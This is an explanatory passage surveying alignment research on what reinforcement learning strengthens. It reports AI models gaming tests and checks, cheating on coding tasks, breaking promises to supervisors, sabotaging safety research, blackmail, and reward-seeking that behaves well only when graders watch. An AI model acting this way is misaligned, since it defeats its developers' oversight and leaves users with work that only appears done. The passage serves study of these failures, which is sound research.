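All these methods fix the principles during training. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead describes how to train a model to apply whatever principles are in its prompt, much as principle-following reward models do when they score answers. The model drafts an answer, criticises it against the principles, and then writes a final version. It first learns this format from examples. Then, in reinforcement learning, a judge model rewards drafts that are at least as good as the original model's, and revisions that improve on their drafts.

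The team trained five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on 125 principles, such as being friendly or presenting information in an accessible way. Each training prompt came with a random selection of these principles, so memorising one fixed set would not have helped. The team then tested the models on 16 principles they had never seen. A judge preferred the trained models' answers in 82.5 to 94.7% of comparisons with the original models, which received the same principles. The trained models also won 66.8 to 86.9% of comparisons with original models that followed step-by-step instructions to draft, criticise and revise their answers.

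Some of the second advantage came from the trained models revising more often. When both models had revised their answers, the trained models won between 55.0% and 82.9% of comparisons, and for the two Olmo models the margin of error included an even result. The trained models' final answers were about twice as long on average, and judges may favour longer answers, but the win rates were almost the same in cases where the trained model's answer was shorter. People preferred the trained models in 85.3% of the comparisons they judged, while the judge model chose them in 91.3%.

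The unseen principles came from the same two collections as the training principles, so they differed more in detail than in kind. Professional standards from finance and medicine were a harder test. The trained models won 63.0 to 90.5% of medical comparisons and 51.5 to 82.4% of financial ones against original models with the same standards in their prompts. The 51.5% result came from a Mistral model and was no better than chance, although the same model had done well on the unseen general principles.

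## Which general habits reinforcement learning strengthens

When Bell and colleagues trained models to apply written principles, a judge model scored only the models' text. Training on these scores makes high-scoring answers more likely and strengthens whatever habits led to them, whether or not the developers wanted those habits.

Suppose a model has to write a function that sorts a list, and an automatic check runs the function on three lists. The model could pass by writing a function that works, or by writing one that recognises the three test lists and returns stored answers. Researchers call the second approach reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the check instead of doing the task. The model might also try to work out what the check tests and then write whatever would pass, which could lead to either kind of function. All three habits can earn full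 marks, so training can strengthen any of them.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A grader is anything that scores the model's outputs, such as a reward model or an automatic check. By this definition, a model can earn high rewards without seeking them. For example, one well-known game-playing agent was supposed to learn to collect a coin but instead learned to run to the right, a shortcut it could follow without any idea of a reward.

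### How a reward changes the frequency of a habit

Researchers have mostly debated these possibilities qualitatively. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The team tested it on several training set-ups.

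A much simpler calculation illustrates what such a pressure is. Zhao's formula for the ideal result of reinforcement learning multiplies each answer's probability by exp(score/β) and rescales. If training takes only a small step in that direction, an answer with probability p and score r changes by about

Δp = η p (r − r̄)

where r̄ is the average score and η is the size of the step. Adding up these changes for all the answers that show some habit gives the change in the habit's frequency, q:

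Δq = η q (1 − q) (average score with the habit − average score without it)

Reinforcement learning strengthens a habit if answers that show it score higher on average than answers that don't, even if the habit didn't cause the higher score.

In an invented example, a model has two habits. Some of its answers exploit a flaw in the check, and some include reasoning about the grader. Answers that exploit the flaw score 1.0, and the others average 0.5. The mean score r̄ is 0.6, and the step size η is 0.25.

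| Invented answers | Share before | Score | Share after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither habit | 60% | 0.5 | 58.5% |
| Only reason about the grader | 20% | 0.5 | 19.5% |
| Only exploit the flaw | 5% | 1.0 | 5.5% |
| Both | 15% | 1.0 | 16.5% |

The share of answers that exploit the flaw rises from 20% to 22%. The share that include reasoning about the grader also rises, from 35% to 36%, because this reasoning usually accompanies the exploit. The reasoning makes no difference to an answer's score, whether or not the answer exploits the flaw. If training continued in the same way until every answer exploited the flaw, 75% of answers would also include reasoning about the grader.

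The factor q(1 − q) is largest when a habit appears in half of the answers and zero when it never appears. Training can't reward a habit that the model never tries, which is why *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that developers should pay attention to what a model explores as well as what they reward. With current models, the starting rate of cheating can be well above zero. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested agents built on six leading models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of the agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any other agent's work.

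This calculation treats each answer separately, but training on one answer also changes the probability of others. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a more general equation for language models. Leaving out noise and correction terms, the change in the probability of answer i is

Δpᵢ = η pᵢ Σⱼ pⱼ Kᵢⱼ Aⱼ

Here Aⱼ is answer j's advantage, meaning how much better it scores than expected, and Kᵢⱼ measures how strongly training on answer j affects answer i. The two answers can belong to different prompts. If K is large between a medical conversation and a coding task, a reward for honesty in the first will also change behaviour in the second. No theory predicts the values of K for a large model, so researchers have to find out by experiment which habits carry over.

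### Rewarding good conduct

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, tested whether the effects of rewarding good conduct carry over to new cases. The OpenAI team chose fifteen traits, including honesty, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. A language model wrote conversations that tested these traits in twelve areas, such as health, law and engineering. In an engineering conversation, for example, caution might mean rolling out a risky firmware update in stages. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response and a list of failures to avoid.

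These conversations made up only 5% of the training mix, and the other 95% was OpenAI's standard reinforcement-learning data. A baseline model started from the same point and used the same amount of computation, all of it on standard data. More training alone therefore can't explain any improvement over the baseline.

On new conversations of the same kind, the trained model scored 0.607 and the baseline 0.406. The team then ran 53 evaluations that other people had built for other purposes, on topics including deception, reward hacking, safety and health. The trained model did better on 44 of them, and the average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correcting for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

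The training conversations covered twelve areas, so some may have resembled the evaluations. Two further runs addressed this. In one, the team removed all the health and science conversations, and the model still improved on health evaluations. In the other, the 5% contained only health conversations, and the team tested the model on other subjects. It did better than the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations, 14 of them significantly, and significantly worse on one. Here are four of the results, with higher scores indicating better behaviour.

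| Evaluation outside health | Baseline | Trained on health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 13.6% | 40.0% |
| Not deceiving in written reasoning | 59.5% | 66.3% |
| Questions about alignment | 94.0% | 98.3% |
| General misalignment | 84.0% | 87.7% (not significant) |

The coding result is the most informative because the test has little in common with medical advice. The task can't be done honestly, so the model has to either cheat or fail. Training on health conversations nearly tripled the score, to 40%, but the model still cheated often.

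Overall similarity to the training conversations can't easily explain this transfer. But the health-only data was restricted only by subject. If it rewarded honesty about medical evidence, a test of honesty about code measures the same trait in a new setting. The study is therefore good evidence that a trait can carry over from one subject to another, but weaker evidence that training on one trait produces others.

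The team's analysis of earlier OpenAI models also suggests that good conduct is not a single trait. Across models from o3 to GPT-5.5, scores on different alignment evaluations had an average rank correlation of only 0.107. One underlying factor explained 28.2% of the variation, compared with the 15 to 21% expected by chance. So the evaluations overlap somewhat, but a model that does well on one may do badly on another.

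The trained model was also harder to push into bad behaviour. Prompts that asked for a harmful persona had less effect on it than on the baseline, while prompts that asked for helpful medical answers worked equally well on both. In another test, the team fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, the kind of data that causes emergent misalignment. The model trained on beneficial traits kept more of its good behaviour outside medicine. However, Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the trait data from that of reinforcement learning in general, because the other model had received no reinforcement learning.

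OpenAI has not released its training data or environments, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026) built their own for *Beneficial Trait RL* and tried to replicate the main results on open models. In each of 100 training steps, a model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 prompts. The replication succeeded on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model improved on trait conversations in areas left out of training and on separate alignment benchmarks, and it became more resistant to harmful persona prompts.

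The results were much weaker on two newer models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their generated conversations may not have been good enough to teach these models much, and that the models had less room to improve. The formula for a habit's frequency makes the second suggestion plausible. For the same difference in score, a habit that appears in 95% of answers grows only about a fifth as fast as one that appears in half of them. Their training method also scores each answer relative to the others for the same prompt, so the model learns nothing from 16 equally good answers. Even so, the effect was clear in OpenAI's models and weak in these two, so it may depend on features of the models that nobody has identified.

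### Rewarding cheating

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that a model began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests as it learned to cheat on coding tasks. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, either by training it on synthetic documents or through its prompt. They then used reinforcement learning on real coding tasks whose checks could be fooled. Besides learning to cheat, the model cooperated with malicious users, for example, and tried to sabotage safety research.

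The effect resembles emergent misalignment from fine-tuning on insecure code. In those experiments, researchers wrote or collected the bad examples, whereas here the model produced the cheats itself and an ordinary reward for passing tests reinforced them. A developer could therefore cause the same problem by accident.

Safety training on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chat, but the model still misbehaved when acting as an agent. Kutasov and colleagues later gave a similar explanation for the Claude 4 models' blackmail, which chat-based safety training had also failed to prevent.

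Outside researchers could not tell whether the result was specific to Claude, because they had no access to its weights or Anthropic's training environments. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reproduces both the document and prompt versions of the experiment using open models and tools. The broader misbehaviour also appeared in these models to some extent.

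When the training prompt said that exploiting the check was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer led to much misbehaviour elsewhere. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting. The usual explanation is that a model that cheats with permission is only following instructions, so the cheating implies nothing about its character, as with the insecure code that users requested for a security class.

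Giving a model permission to cheat during training, a method called inoculation prompting, has limits as a remedy for misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment could return when a later prompt resembled the one that gave permission in training. Højmark and colleagues likewise describe the method as a partial solution. It also leaves the model with a habit of cheating on tests, which most developers don't want.

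How far cheating generalises depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes coding problems with 26 kinds of flawed check, some as trivial as passing any program that contains a particular comment. The researchers fine-tuned models on some of the exploits and tested them on others. GPT-OSS models became better at finding the new exploits whether or not the prompt asked them to cheat, while Qwen models improved only when it did. One explanation is that the Qwen models learned how to cheat when asked, while the GPT-OSS models also became more inclined to cheat.

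Cheating can also spread between models without any change to their weights. In Vaid's experiments, agents worked on problems in teams and could read what their teammates had submitted. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94% of teammates cheated. When these agents moved to a new problem with an empty record, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents who had earlier seen only an empty record. Rejecting the cheat offered limited protection, since 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had turned it down. These agents learned from their prompts, so the experiment doesn't directly test the effects of training. But if developers train agents in teams that share their work, one agent's discovery could quickly lead the others to try the same cheat more often, and the reward would then reinforce it more often.

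### Opposed beliefs about the grader

MacDiarmid's model clearly cheated, but a reward-seeking model is harder to detect. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to please the grader will behave the same as one that tries to do what they want. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, told the two apart by changing what a model believed about its grader.

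The experiment used two copies of the same model, each fine-tuned on a different set of synthetic documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, while in the other these preferences are reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise they had made to a supervisor. The next table shows the behaviour expected from three idealised models.

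| What the documents claim | Model that follows the grader | Model that follows leadership | Model that ignores both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards completion, leadership prefers honesty | Breaks promise | Keeps promise | No difference |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers completion | Keeps promise | Breaks promise | No difference |

Both sets of documents discuss honesty and task completion, and they differ only in how they assign preferences. If documents about honesty simply make a model more honest, they should do so for both copies. The team could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt instead, but a capable model might disbelieve the claim or recognise it as a test. When the team examined how models respond to stated preferences, GPT-5.5 in one case treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user.

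The team applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement-learning run. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

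The late version's behaviour, including its good behaviour, depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. It kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents said OpenAI's leadership preferred task completion. Someone who saw only those results might have called the model honest.

The difference measures which authority has more influence. A model that gave equal weight to the grader and to leadership would score zero, so a low score doesn't prove that a model ignores its grader. In the early version, both sets of documents also reduced promise-breaking to well below its original rate, probably because they made the model think about honesty more.

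A second experiment used coding styles that carry little moral weight, such as whether to put text in double quotes. The documents gave different style preferences to graders, users and developers, and the team measured which preference the model's code followed in 14 evaluations. As training progressed, the code followed the grader's preference more often on average. The balance between the other authorities changed comparatively little when their preferences conflicted. This is evidence that the model did not just become better at following whatever the documents described. But the strength of the trend varied between evaluations, and all the versions of the model came from a single training run.

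The team checked the method by applying it to the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and to versions that others had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the ordinary model and 86 for the versions trained to cheat, so the method detects a difference where we would expect one. The result also suggests that learning particular cheats can make a model more attentive to graders in general, which fits the broad effects that MacDiarmid's team found.

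Some models write openly about pleasing their graders. In evaluations designed to bring this out, the two main versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30 to 32% of their transcripts, but took the action that suited the grader in 39 to 42%, so reading a model's reasoning would miss some cases. A model can also mention a grader in its reasoning without this affecting its final action, so Højmark and colleagues prefer to measure changes in behaviour.

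A reward-seeking model behaves well while an accurate grader is watching, but it may misbehave when the grader is absent or mistaken, because it has learned no other standard for those cases. Safety training may not change this. If developers penalise the model for lying in some situation, it may learn only that graders dislike lying in that situation. These are arguments more than findings, although Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which safety training generalised less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

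### What more varied training favours

The usual remedy for a shortcut is more varied training. For example, one photograph with a yellow pixel would rule out the red-pixel rule that Aaronson and colleagues describe. By this reasoning, a model trained in enough different situations should learn the intended principle, because every other rule will have failed in at least one of them.

Reward-seeking may be an exception. Højmark and colleagues describe following the grader's preferences as a general strategy that scores well in many environments, and they expect models to rely on it more as reinforcement learning continues. If they are right, making training more varied without increasing the total amount could favour reward-seeking as well as the intended principle.

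A made-up example shows why. Suppose a trick raises the score by 0.4 but works in only one environment, while a general strategy raises the score by 0.1 in every environment. The table gives the average pressure towards using each one in the environment where the trick works, when training is divided equally among all the environments. Full transfer means that learning the strategy in one environment strengthens it just as much in all the others.

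| Number of environments | Trick | General strategy, full transfer | General strategy, no transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.005 |

The trick has four times the advantage of the general strategy when there is one environment. With twenty environments, the general strategy has five times the advantage of the trick, if what the model learns in one environment carries over to the rest. Without that transfer, adding environments slows the learning of both equally, and the trick stays ahead.

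So far, this agrees with the usual advice. The intended principle is also a general strategy, so variety should favour it over memorised test answers, the preference for length and any other rule that works only in some cases. The disagreement is about what happens once only the principle and reward-seeking remain. The yellow pixel remedy works because the bad rule gives the wrong answer and loses reward. A reward-seeking model that understands its grader doesn't lose reward in any environment. Højmark and colleagues point out that training therefore cannot penalise it, however many environments the developers add.

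Flawed graders make the problem worse. In another invented case, a model that follows the intended principle scores 1.0 where the grader is accurate, but 0.5 in the 10% of environments where the grader is flawed. A model that always works out what the grader rewards scores 1.0 everywhere. The first model averages 0.95 and the second 1.0. Adding more environments with equally unreliable graders leaves this gap unchanged, but repairing the graders closes it.

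Inoculation prompting could also close this gap in scores. If the prompt gives permission to exploit a flawed check, a model that simply follows instructions will exploit it and also score 1.0. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues this and adds that reward-seeking is just one of a family of motivations that could score equally well in training. According to the essay, it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Equal scores only remove the pressure against the intended principle. The model's eventual motivation then depends on how common each one was at the start and how easily the model learns to act on it.

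The invented case also assumes that the reward-seeking model always correctly infers what its grader rewards. In practice it has to guess, and it may guess wrong when the grader is unfamiliar. A model that simply does the task well doesn't have to guess. Varying the graders might therefore put reward-seeking at a disadvantage in a way that varying the tasks does not. This disadvantage may not last, because the model can get better at guessing as it trains across environments.

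Greater variety might also fail to produce any general strategy. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* argues that the outcome depends on how easily a model can tell its training environments apart and how much pressure it is under to reuse the same internal machinery. A model might learn one strategy for everything, a different strategy for each recognisable setting, or a series of strategies that keep replacing one another. Højmark and colleagues also expect reward-seeking to depend on context. A model might try to please users in ordinary chat and think about graders only in tasks that look like its training environments.

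The experiments so far do not settle which effect of variety is larger. The o3 results show that grader-following increased during training, but they compare earlier and later versions from one run, not narrower and broader sets of environments. MacDiarmid's team found that a more varied set of safety-training prompts reduced the misbehaviour that cheating had caused, which supports the usual advice. In the OpenAI study, training on health conversations alone reduced cheating on code, so at least some good habits can spread without variety of subject. But the study's evaluations also used graders, so a model that had become better at producing what graders reward could have improved on many of these evaluations without becoming more honest.
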